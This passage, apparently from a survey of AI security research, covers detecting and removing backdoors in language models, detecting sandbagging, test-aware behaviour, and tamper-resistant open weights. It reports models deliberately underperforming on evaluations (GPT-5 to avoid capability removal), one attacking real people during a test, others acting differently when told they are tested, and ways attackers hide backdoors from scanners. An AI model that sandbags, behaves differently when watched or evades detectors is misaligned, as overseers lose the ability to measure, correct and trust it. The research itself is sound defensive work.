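### Reconstructing the trigger

TrojAI's most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger, was to work backwards from the misbehaviour to an input that causes it. For an image classifier, the defender needs the model and some clean pictures $x_1, \dots, x_N$. For each possible target label, a program looks for a patch that makes the model give that label to all of them:

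$$\min_{m,\,t}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{loss}\big(f((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot t),\ \text{target}\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert.$$

Here $m$ marks which pixels the patch covers, $t$ gives their colours, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the last term penalises large patches. A large enough patch can make the model label any picture "cat" by covering it with a picture of a cat. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, the model may have a backdoor for it. The search also produces a patch that anyone can test on new pictures, which a weight statistic does not.

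The search is slow because a program may have to try every label, or every pair of labels. Existing scanners would have needed about 50 hours to check each of the 2022 object detectors, but the organisers allowed ten minutes. A team from Purdue University reduced the time to a few hundred seconds by starting with the most suspicious pairs and dropping unpromising candidates early.

False alarms were a persistent problem. Networks pick up shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and a patch that exploits a shortcut behaves much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans. The Purdue team filtered some of them out by checking whether the patch only reproduced the ordinary differences between two classes, which improved one scanner's accuracy by 17% to 41%. The distinction may matter less to a buyer than in a competition, because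 an attacker can also exploit a natural weak spot.

The method assumes a small trigger that looks the same every time. It searches for this trigger by following the slope of the loss, as training does. Researchers at Indiana University showed that an attacker can reshape this slope without weakening the backdoor, so that the search no longer reaches the trigger.

**Language models.** Text changes only by whole tokens, so a search for the trigger has no gradient to follow. Two of the programs for text classifiers solved this by searching over blends of words, such as 60% of one word and 40% of another, and gradually forcing each blend towards a single word. That still leaves an enormous number of possible phrases, so for language models the Purdue team searched for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger.

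Their program, BAIT, relies on the fact that training a model to produce a fixed sentence makes each word of that sentence a strong cue for the next, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word, adding it to a set of harmless prompts and checking whether the model continues with the same words almost regardless of the prompt. If so, it reports a backdoor. In the April 2024 round, BAIT ranked the models perfectly, as did a program from the research institute SRI. In the team's own broader test on 125 language models, BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for adapted versions of older methods.

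The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because the round had only 12 test models. If six of them had backdoors, a detector that misses one altered model in five would still catch all six about a quarter of the time ($0.8^6 \approx 0.26$). The altered models also used random sentences as both triggers and outputs, which is the situation BAIT was built for. A coding assistant that inserts a different security flaw into each program has no fixed sentence for BAIT to find. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem because triggers can be abstract ideas or the course of a conversation.

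Other results support that judgement. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028", and gave the defender a considerable advantage by revealing the bad behaviour in advance. They reconstructed the triggers of simple backdoors, but their methods failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* introduced a benchmark with several kinds of attack, including one designed to escape detection. Some techniques could detect that a model had been poisoned, but none could reliably uncover the backdoor.

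Haselhorst and colleagues describe Trigger in the Haystack, a 2026 scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft. Language models memorise some of their training text and can be made to repeat it. The scanner gets a model to leak such text, looks for fragments that could be triggers, and tests how each one affects the output and the attention pattern inside the network. It needs no further training and no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, and it has recovered working triggers from poisoned models.

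The scanner misses backdoors that the model did not learn by memorising poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs of memorisation, although their own method could amplify those signs. Someone who edits the weights directly leaves no poisoned text for the scanner to recover.

### Matching a second model to the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues wanted a detector that works without knowing the trigger, the behaviour or the exact base model. The defender takes a public model believed to be clean and fine-tunes it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, not to give good answers but to reproduce the suspect's activations in every layer. The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns everything about the suspect except the hidden part. The defender then runs both models on a broad set of test prompts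 and measures how far apart their activations are:

$$s(x) = \sum_{\text{layers } l} \lVert h_l^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \rVert.$$

A large difference marks a prompt on which the suspect model does something that ordinary prompts didn't reveal. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also produce large differences, so the defender doesn't need to find the exact trigger.

One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by a version of this score that compares only directions. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, even though they do not activate the backdoor. Prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 standard deviations above. The top of the list would give a reader a good idea of what to test next.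 All eight backdoored models produced a clear signal on their triggers, as did a model trained to sandbag. The signal for political censorship in two Chinese models was much weaker.

The method ranks groups but does not determine whether a model has a backdoor. Even a clean model has a top ten, and 26 of 518 groups will always be in the top 5%, so someone has to read the top-ranked groups and try to provoke bad behaviour. If the trigger is a meaningless string, no prompts are close to it in meaning, and the method can flag it only if the string itself appears among the test prompts. Each audit also requires a new fine-tuning run. All the tested models had between 7 and 9 billion weights.

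Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the public one. They conclude that this attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. Their figures are less reassuring:

| Strength of hiding | Backdoor works when triggered | Rank of the Harry Potter group (of 518) |
|---|---|---|
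| None | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 86 |

A backdoor that works 48% of the time is still dangerous in an agent that encounters the trigger repeatedly. Few auditors would read as far as the 31st group. The experiment covered only the Harry Potter backdoor, and the researchers call this part of their analysis preliminary.

### Seven edited neurons

In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues reported tests of a backdoor they made by editing seven of more than 12,000 neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model that operates a computer through typed commands. The edited model issued the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test runs that contained the trigger and in none of the harmless runs they checked. A single short command can give an attacker control of the machine.

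The study's summary describes two larger models as equally vulnerable, but for one of them, Qwen3.6-27B, the success rate was 51.0% or 83.7%, depending on how many examples the researchers used to prepare the edit. The edited version performed about as well as the original on a mathematics test and a set of computer tasks. Claude Code, an AI system, had found the underlying weakness on its own in February 2026, and Microsoft shared it with security teams elsewhere before publication.

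AI agents also built a detector for this backdoor. It scans the weights and needs no clean copy for comparison, because the altered neurons have an unusual structure. The detector flagged 91.4% of the edited test models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. An edit that doesn't show up in benchmarks can therefore still be fairly visible in the weights.

### What a flag and a clean scan are worth

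How much a flag means depends on how common altered models are, which nobody knows. Suppose it is one model in 1,000. A public site that runs the detector on a million models can then expect these results:

| | Altered | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 914 | 96,903 | 97,817 |
| Not flagged | 86 | 902,097 | 902,183 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the flagged models, only

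$$\frac{914}{97{,}817} \approx 0.93\%$$

are altered, or about one in 107. The site could not simply delete everything the detector flags, because it would remove nearly 97,000 harmless models to catch 914 bad ones. For half of all flagged models to be altered, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 9.7% to about 0.09%.

A second scan helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. With the same error rates and fully independent errors, about 8% of the models that both scans flag would be altered. Two programs that look for the same structure in the weights will tend to flag the same harmless models, so the second adds little. A flag is stronger evidence when there is already reason to suspect the model. If one in ten models from a certain uploader is altered, about half of those flagged will be altered.

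How much a clean scan lowers the risk depends on the methods attackers use. If they all use the kind of edit on which Zeng and colleagues measured the 91.4% detection rate, 86 of the 902,183 models that pass are altered, or about one in 10,500, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan. Suppose instead that half of them use a method that evades the detector, so that it flags their models no more often than clean ones. About 495 altered models then pass, and the risk after a clean scan is one in 1,825. If all attackers use such a method, the risk stays at one in 1,000.

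Nobody can measure in advance how often a scanner will catch unknown attacks, and attackers can lower that rate by practising against any scanner they can download. For some specially built networks, the cryptographic theorems rule out an efficient scanner that does noticeably better than guessing. Zeng and colleagues therefore advise users to treat audits as "evidence, not guarantees", and Haselhorst and colleagues warn against using their method as a safety certificate.

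### Removing a backdoor after finding it

A buyer can reject a suspicious model or try to repair it. Repair was TrojAI's second goal, and Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. Their programme scored repairs by

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{attack success before} - \text{after}}{\text{attack success before}} \times \frac{\text{ability after}}{\text{ability before}},$$

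which is 1 if the backdoor is gone and the model is as capable as before. On a leaderboard for language models from late 2024, the best entry scored 0.52.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports better results. Its program searches for words that act like a trigger, identifies the neurons that respond to them, and disables about 0.1% of the model's neurons. On six open models, this reduced the success rate of attacks by more than 95%, while the models kept an average of 97% of their normal performance.

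The approach works better when triggers aren't very specific. Li and colleagues found that altered versions of a trigger also set off the backdoors they studied, so a defender can work with an approximation. Near-matches mostly failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so how closely a reconstructed trigger has to match the original evidently depends on the attack. Position can also matter. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, moving the trigger from the start of the prompt to the end reduced the success rate from 66% to 18%, although they call the effect of position minimal.

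A 95% reduction can still leave an attacker with good odds. If an attack that worked 70% of the time now works 3.5% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.035)^{20} \approx 51\%.$$

A repair can also do damage that goes unnoticed. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the harm steering does to a model's written answers, so a repaired model needs tests on the kind of work it will do.

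## Detecting capabilities that a model conceals

Scanners and trigger searches look for something that an altered model does and an honest one doesn't. A sandbagging model may never do such a thing. It gives wrong answers in a test, as a weak model would, so the evaluator can't tell from the low score alone whether the model lacks the capability or is hiding it.

### A low score has two explanations

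Testing misses a backdoor because the tester almost never hits on the trigger. A sandbagging model, however, conceals its ability on every question, so asking more questions measures its score more precisely but doesn't show whether a low score reflects inability or concealment.

Suppose that a strong model imitates a weak one perfectly whenever someone tests it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a low-scoring model is hiding something are

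$$\frac{P(\text{hiding}\mid\text{answers})}{P(\text{weak}\mid\text{answers})} = \frac{P(\text{hiding})}{P(\text{weak})}\times\frac{P(\text{answers}\mid\text{hiding})}{P(\text{answers}\mid\text{weak})}.$$

Both kinds of model give any particular set of answers with the same probability, so the last fraction is 1, and the evaluator should be exactly as suspicious after a million answers as before the first. To learn more, the evaluator has to find an input that makes the model stop imitating, or examine or change the weights.

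A model can come to conceal an ability without an attacker. A developer who tries to delete dangerous knowledge with a shallow method may only suppress it. A model may also conceal an ability strategically. Apollo Research tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025, and *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* found that the model would deliberately underperform in tests to avoid having capabilities removed, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal.

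### Password-locked models

To test a detection method, researchers need models that they know are concealing a capability. They usually use password-locked models, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes an early version. The model learned to imitate a strong model's answers when the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" appeared before and after a problem, and a weak model's answers otherwise. Many of the training examples with weak answers contained a wrong password, such as a remark about catching a swordfish, presumably so that the model would give strong answers only with the right one.

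The password gives the researchers a known answer to check against. If the model's score rises when they supply the password, the model already had the ability, provided that the password itself doesn't help with the task.

Such a model has obvious weaknesses as a stand-in for strategic concealment. Training installs the underperformance directly, so the model doesn't need to work out when to fail or how badly. A model that had to reason about this might be easier to catch, because its written reasoning could reveal the concealment. But it might also notice and resist attempts to draw out the ability, which a model trained to fail automatically can't do.

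### An auditing game with five models

The most thorough test of detection methods is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic published in December 2025. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, science questions, tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, and hacking puzzles. To count as sandbagging, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test with its password than without it.

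The blue team had all the weights but did not know which original models the red team had started from. For comparison it had one small model that it knew to be honest, Llama-3.1-8B. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second it had another 80 and could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought it was that each model was sandbagging:

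| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, switches languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model made to look bigger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team classified only Oak correctly and wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. In the second phase, it classified Cedar and Maple correctly but switched to the wrong answer on Oak, so it got two of the five models right. The percentages it gave probably overstate its confidence, because it could win only by giving at least 90% to every sandbagging model.

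Calling all five models honest would have been right for three of them, and tossing a coin for each model would give two or fewer correct answers half the time. Five models and one blue team are too few to establish how often these methods fail in general, but the reasons for the mistakes are more informative than their number.

Cedar, a 70-billion-weight model, had learned to reproduce the small model's probabilities for each next token, not just its answers. One question was how many musical instruments were in a list that also contained a couch and four chairs. Cedar correctly answered 11 when given the password. Without it, Cedar answered 8, after the same sort of muddled counting that led the small model to answer 6. Cedar's training data had included school mathematics, conversations and web text but nothing from the tests, so Cedar also imitated the small model on tasks that the red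 team had not trained it on.

The blue team made the opposite mistake with Yew, a copy of the small honest model with extra layers that did nothing. Although the team had that same small model as its trusted reference, it put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95%. Yew looked like a larger model, so the team expected more of it and took ordinary failings, such as repeating a command that had already failed, to be deliberate. An AI program that helped read the transcripts made similar errors, such as flagging Baobab's 49.9% accuracy on science questions as suspiciously close to 50%.

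Changing the system prompt did not help the blue team much in detecting sandbagging. Some of the sixteen prompts it tried, such as Bible verses, had no obvious reason to improve an honest model's scores, but honest models often improved anyway, some of them more than Cedar did. An eight-point rise on the hacking puzzles led the team to suspect Oak correctly, but the team was even more confident in its wrong conclusion that Oak was sandbagging on a reasoning test.

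The blue team had done better in an easier trial game. It caught one of two sandbagging models by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms. The honest models in that game had no odd habits, and the sandbagging models had learned from a model instructed to do badly, which sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes.

### Why the probes raised false alarms

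Probes gave the best evidence of the first phase. The blue team trained them to distinguish a model's activations when it played an honest character from those when it played a dishonest one. Cedar scored high for dishonesty in many tests. Later analysis showed that its scores fell when the researchers supplied the password, and that wrong answers alone didn't explain the difference.

The blue team didn't trust these results enough to act on them, and it had some reason not to. The red team had deliberately trained Baobab and Oak to use double negatives and to repeat the options in multiple-choice questions, because it had seen probes react to such habits before, and the probes reacted again. A probe trained on false statements may well respond when a model repeats wrong answers, although the researchers did not establish that this was the cause. The blue team could see which words set off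 the probes but had no way to remove the effect of those words from the results.

A probe score also means little without a baseline. The blue team used a small set of ordinary conversations, and Maple's scores were higher than that baseline. With a larger and more varied set, the difference disappeared. The baseline conversations have to resemble the test, but it must also be certain that the model isn't deceiving anyone in them, which is impossible with an untrusted model. If it is already deceptive in the baseline conversations, its test scores will look normal.

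The probes failed altogether on Oak, where their scores did not differ between the locked and unlocked versions of the model. The blue team avoided being misled because it had checked the probes by instructing the model to underperform, and saw that their scores didn't rise.

After the game, the researchers tried probes they had trained specifically on sandbagging, which were about as useful. They also looked at sparse autoencoders. Some of the features active in Cedar and Oak concerned programming errors or hedging, which might have aroused suspicion. But in the honest model from which both came, the most active feature during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, which an auditor could easily have mistaken for a sign of sandbagging.

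### Training on a single correct answer

In the second phase, the blue team took one transcript of a stronger model, Claude, solving a test problem. It fine-tuned the suspect on that transcript many times and kept the version with the best score. This restored every sandbagging model's full performance on the task. Cedar even did better than it had with its password.

One worked example in chemistry can't teach a model much chemistry, so a large improvement suggests that the knowledge was already in the weights and that training only changed whether the model used it. But honest models also fail to use everything they know, perhaps because they misread the format or give up early, and an example can correct that too. Baobab gained 10 points on science questions, and the trusted small model gained 10 on part of a reasoning test. In tic-tac-toe, nearly every model rose to almost 100%, because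 the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves it had just seen.

The size of a gain is therefore a poor measure of how much a model was hiding. Later analysis showed that a demonstration would have raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by about 35 points, although Oak's password raised the score by only 13. The blue team missed Oak during the game because it ran out of time to train on those puzzles.

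The researchers conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous doesn't need to know why its first score was low. If training also raises an honest model's score, the first score was too low for that model too. For now, they recommend that developers train models on the tasks in a test before relying on the result.

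This requires a correct demonstration of the task, which may not exist for open-ended research. A demonstration of a different task may not be enough. Training Cedar on one science answer raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points, but Oak, which sandbagged only on those puzzles, showed almost no such transfer. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had worked in earlier studies, didn't improve any of them and lowered most test scores.

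If evaluators can at least recognise good work, they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens the successful ones. A model can defeat this by hardly ever succeeding. If it produces a full-strength solution once in a million attempts, the chance that 10,000 attempts include one is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%,$$

and without a success there is nothing to strengthen. A model might also perform well wherever it recognises training and go on sandbagging elsewhere. The auditing game didn't test either strategy.

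### Adding noise to the weights

Another way to disturb the concealment is to add small random numbers to the weights. An honest model usually gets worse. A sandbagging model may get better if the noise damages whatever holds its performance down before it damages the ability itself. Researchers measure this with the ratio

$$\xi = \frac{\text{highest accuracy at any noise level}}{\text{accuracy without noise}}.$$

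Early results were encouraging. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) tested models instructed to underperform and password-locked models, and noise raised the scores of both. For the instructed models, 61% to 100% of random trials, depending on the model, produced a higher ratio than any the researchers had seen in the same model when it was not sandbagging. When a prompt contained the password, noise never improved a locked model's score, as one would expect if the method responds only to concealment.

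That contrast largely disappeared when the auditing-game researchers tried a version of the method on Cedar and Oak in 2025. The ratio averaged 1.094 on tests where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 where they were performing well. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but individual ratios varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.116 and 0.076. If the ratios are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen sandbagged test has a higher ratio than a randomly chosen normal test only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cedar improved by as much as a quarter on two tests, but it often improved with its password too, so noise apparently also helps models that are underperforming for reasons other than sandbagging. Models that were only instructed to sandbag had typically doubled their scores, which made them much easier to detect.

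Taking the highest of many scores also inflates the ratio. Even without noise, a model with a true accuracy of 50% will score about 59% in the best of 20 independent runs of 100 questions, which gives a ratio of about 1.2. An evaluator can correct for this only by running the same test on an honest model of similar ability, which may not exist for a new model. Repeating a long computer task at many noise levels also takes a lot of compute.

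### What a failed attempt proves

Evaluators call all these attempts to bring out a model's full ability elicitation. Let $s(m)$ be the score a model reaches with elicitation method $m$, such as a certain prompt, set of tools or short training run. Its capability $C$ is the best score that any method could produce. An evaluator who has tried $k$ methods knows only that

$$C \ge \max\big(s(m_1), \dots, s(m_k)\big).$$

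If any method gets a model to reach a given score, the model can do at least that well. Failed attempts don't set an upper limit, however many there are, because the next method might work. To treat a low score as an upper limit, someone has to argue that at least one of the methods tried is close to the best. That argument depends on what attackers and future researchers will think of, so the weights alone aren't enough to make it. The auditing-game researchers also had no reliable way to verify that a model had lost an ability, so their rules did not allow the honest models' scores to fall by more than five points.

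Even a lower limit on a model's capability applies only to what the test measures. Copying a winning sequence at tic-tac-toe does not show that a model can play the game. If the weights are downloadable, though, it matters little whether a short training run revealed a skill or taught it, because anyone who has the weights can do the same training.

A high score can also leave the upper limit of a model's capabilities unknown. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit quickly. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not set a limit without more hard tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The test scores alone do not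 prove this estimate, which also drew on the trend in earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that sandbags only in tests has to recognise a test and act differently when it does. Frequent suspicion during tests doesn't show that a model can recognise them, because it might suspect a test just as often in ordinary conversations.

Evaluators therefore need to compare both kinds of input and separate what a model can recognise from what it happens to mention. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined four models' ability to distinguish tests from deployment and their tendency to do so.

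A model's statements about whether it is being tested are also weak evidence of why it behaves as it does. In a security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation and found that the model often gave invalid justifications for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. OpenAI reports that a model can correctly identify an alignment test and then misjudge what the test rewards, and that in some cases the model's reasoning was so convoluted that researchers couldn't tell whether it believed it was in a test.

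Anthropic has also looked inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the figures for Mythos 5.2, a successor to Mythos 5. An investigator with interpretability tools read the model's internal state during automated audits, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found such an influence in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little indication of how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. It might have made the model's choices more honest or less honest.

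The simplest way to find out is to change only what the model is told, keeping the weights and the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes such a test of Claude Fable 5.2, using a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, the rates were 57% and 53%.

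This is direct evidence that one set of weights behaves differently when the input is labeled as a test. The evidence comes from a few days' work in a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also concerns good conduct rather than ability, so it doesn't show that Fable 5.2 hides skills. But measuring only the version with the extra line would have underestimated the rate of shortcuts by a factor of nearly five.

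Apollo Research (2026) warns that the problem will become harder to see, because more capable models will probably be better at concealing that they have recognised a test. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists a similar concern among the limitations of its own safety argument, namely that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes. Monitoring models in use could catch some of what tests miss, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in pre-release tests, several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

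### Models that reason about their own training

Elicitation by training works only if the training changes how the model behaves. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found an early sign that a model might interfere with that change. While reading transcripts of routine tests at Apollo Research, they noticed that GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally reasoned that its actions might become training material and strengthen the same behaviour in future models. It sometimes took this into account when deciding what to do. Nobody had prompted this reasoning, and the tasks did not mention training.

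A model would need this kind of reasoning to protect a hidden goal or ability by behaving so well in training that there was nothing to correct. In the GLM-5.3 examples, however, the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted.

The transcripts show that the final model can reason this way without being prompted to. They don't show that it did so during training, or that doing so changed the weights. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reinforcement learning, in which the model learned to speculate about what its graders would reward. Testing this would require searching the transcripts of the training run and comparing versions of the model saved along the way, which someone with only the final weights cannot do.

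## Making released weights resist further training

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further to remove its refusals or add a backdoor and then redistribute it, even if the original weights passed every check at release. A published hash can reveal the change but not prevent it. Some developers therefore try to make the weights hard to retrain for harmful purposes.

### Counting the attacker's steps

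Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by the number of training steps an attacker needs. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, make this exact. An attack protocol $\mathcal{A}$ fixes which weights the attacker trains, with which algorithm and with what step size. If $\theta$ stands for the released weights, $\theta_t$ for the weights after $t$ steps and $L$ for the loss on the attacker's data, the resistance to that attack is

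$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A}) = \min\{t : \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\},$$

the first step at which the average loss falls to the attacker's target, $\epsilon$. A certificate is a lower bound on this number that follows from some property of the release and holds for every attack in a stated family.

The number of training steps is only a rough measure of the time and money an attack takes. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

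Most studies of tamper resistance use the loss on harmful requests or on dangerous knowledge, so they measure how quickly an attacker can strip a safeguard or restore an ability. To measure resistance to a backdoor, a study would need a loss that rewards bad behaviour when the trigger is present and normal behaviour otherwise. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet tested tamper-resistant training against determined attempts to insert backdoors. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists backdoor insertion among the changes that developers' worst-case tests should cover, and adds that current safeguards typically fail across that range.

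*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) studies planting backdoors in 18 open-weight models of several architectures, but some of its records are incomplete or reconstructed. The paper warns that its scores do not prove robustness against attackers who adapt. Some of the edits it tested remained visible in a comparison with reference weights.

Weights that resist having their safeguards removed may not resist backdoors. Zeng and colleagues planted theirs by editing seven neurons directly, and counting fine-tuning steps doesn't measure how hard such an edit is. Removing knowledge from a model also doesn't hinder a backdoor that needs only skills the model keeps. A model that knows nothing about pathogens can still learn to run a command when it reads a certain phrase.

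### How defences try to slow retraining

**Adversarial training** rehearses the attack before release. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples, notes how the weights move, and trains the original to behave well even after such a move. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a version called PATCHER, which minimises

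$$\alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta).$$

Here $\delta$ is the total change in the weights during the simulated attack, $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on safe answers, and $\alpha$ sets how much the attacked model counts. Earlier methods simulated short attacks because they needed a new simulation for every step of the defence. PATCHER reuses each $\delta$ for many steps, so it can simulate longer attacks. However, according to the theory behind PATCHER, the bound on the error in the training signal grows with the difference in length between the simulated attack and the real one, and the attacker chooses the length of the real one.

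After an attack with one harmful dataset, the PATCHER model complied with 18.2% of the requests in a standard collection, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary fine-tuning and 91.2% for TAR, an earlier adversarial method. PATCHER's advertised reductions of 53% to 68% relative to the next-best method all come from attacks with this dataset. After an attack with another dataset, the rates were 71.4% for PATCHER and 76.1% for ordinary fine-tuning.

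**Unlearning** tries to remove an ability the model already has. One such method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful text produces activations unrelated to the original ones, while activations for ordinary text stay the same.

**Data filtering** keeps the model from learning the material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological weapons, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general abilities.

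O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing topics. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the post-training defences the team tried. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on filtering.

The filtered models could still answer questions on the topic if the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the researchers' defences withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage.

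**Changing how the weights respond to training** leaves the knowledge in place. In *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the developer adds a fixed layer with a matrix $W$ chosen so that $hW = 0$ for the activations $h$ that certain harmful texts produce. Every term in the training signal that passes back through this layer contains a factor of $hW$ or its counterpart $hW^{\top}$, so harmful examples cannot change the earlier layers. A second added component restores the model's normal output. The paper excludes attackers who delete, bypass or replace the layer, and assumes the developer protects it by some other means, such as encryption. With fully open weights, an attacker could remove it.

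Others have tried to release something that users can run without receiving the original weights. TaylorMLP replaces some of the weights with coefficients of a mathematical series. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines security for such schemes and shows that the original parameters can be recovered from TaylorMLP. Preventing exact recovery is the weakest of the security goals it defines, since an attacker can do a lot of harm without recovering the parameters exactly.

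### Tests by independent attackers

Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of training steps or more. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attack the same defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a similar figure for tamper-resistant unlearning.

The broadest comparison, *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, February 2026), attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights in nine ways. Eight of the attacks change the weights, and the ninth alters internal values while the model runs. For each model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings. Among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth, they kept the one that produced the most harmful answers. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1.

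Every model's worst score was above 0.74. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made the models more harmful. Five of the 21 models had published defences. TAR was the most effective of these, lowering the worst score by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model, so the defence had made the model much less useful.

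TamperBench includes an attack with "backdoor" in its name, but the attack uses only harmful training examples and is scored on harmful answers, so it measures the removal of refusals, not the planting of hidden behaviour.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves. In the two models fine-tuned for conversation, most defences left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level. Defences did better against a deliberately weak attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. With tuned settings, one defence reduced harmfulness in Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences may therefore help a company that accidentally fine-tunes on slightly contaminated data, but they don't stop someone who wants a harmful model. TamperBench did not test data filtering.

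Three months later, *A Few Steps Further* (2026) explained why promising results tend to disappear as training continues. Each defence it reviewed is designed against a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack, but nothing enforces that limit after release. In tests of six defences on four models, harmfulness rose in all 72 defended runs as the same attack continued. When the attack on Llama-3.1 used the largest training steps, the defences made almost no difference, with final harmfulness within 0.013 of the undefended model's.

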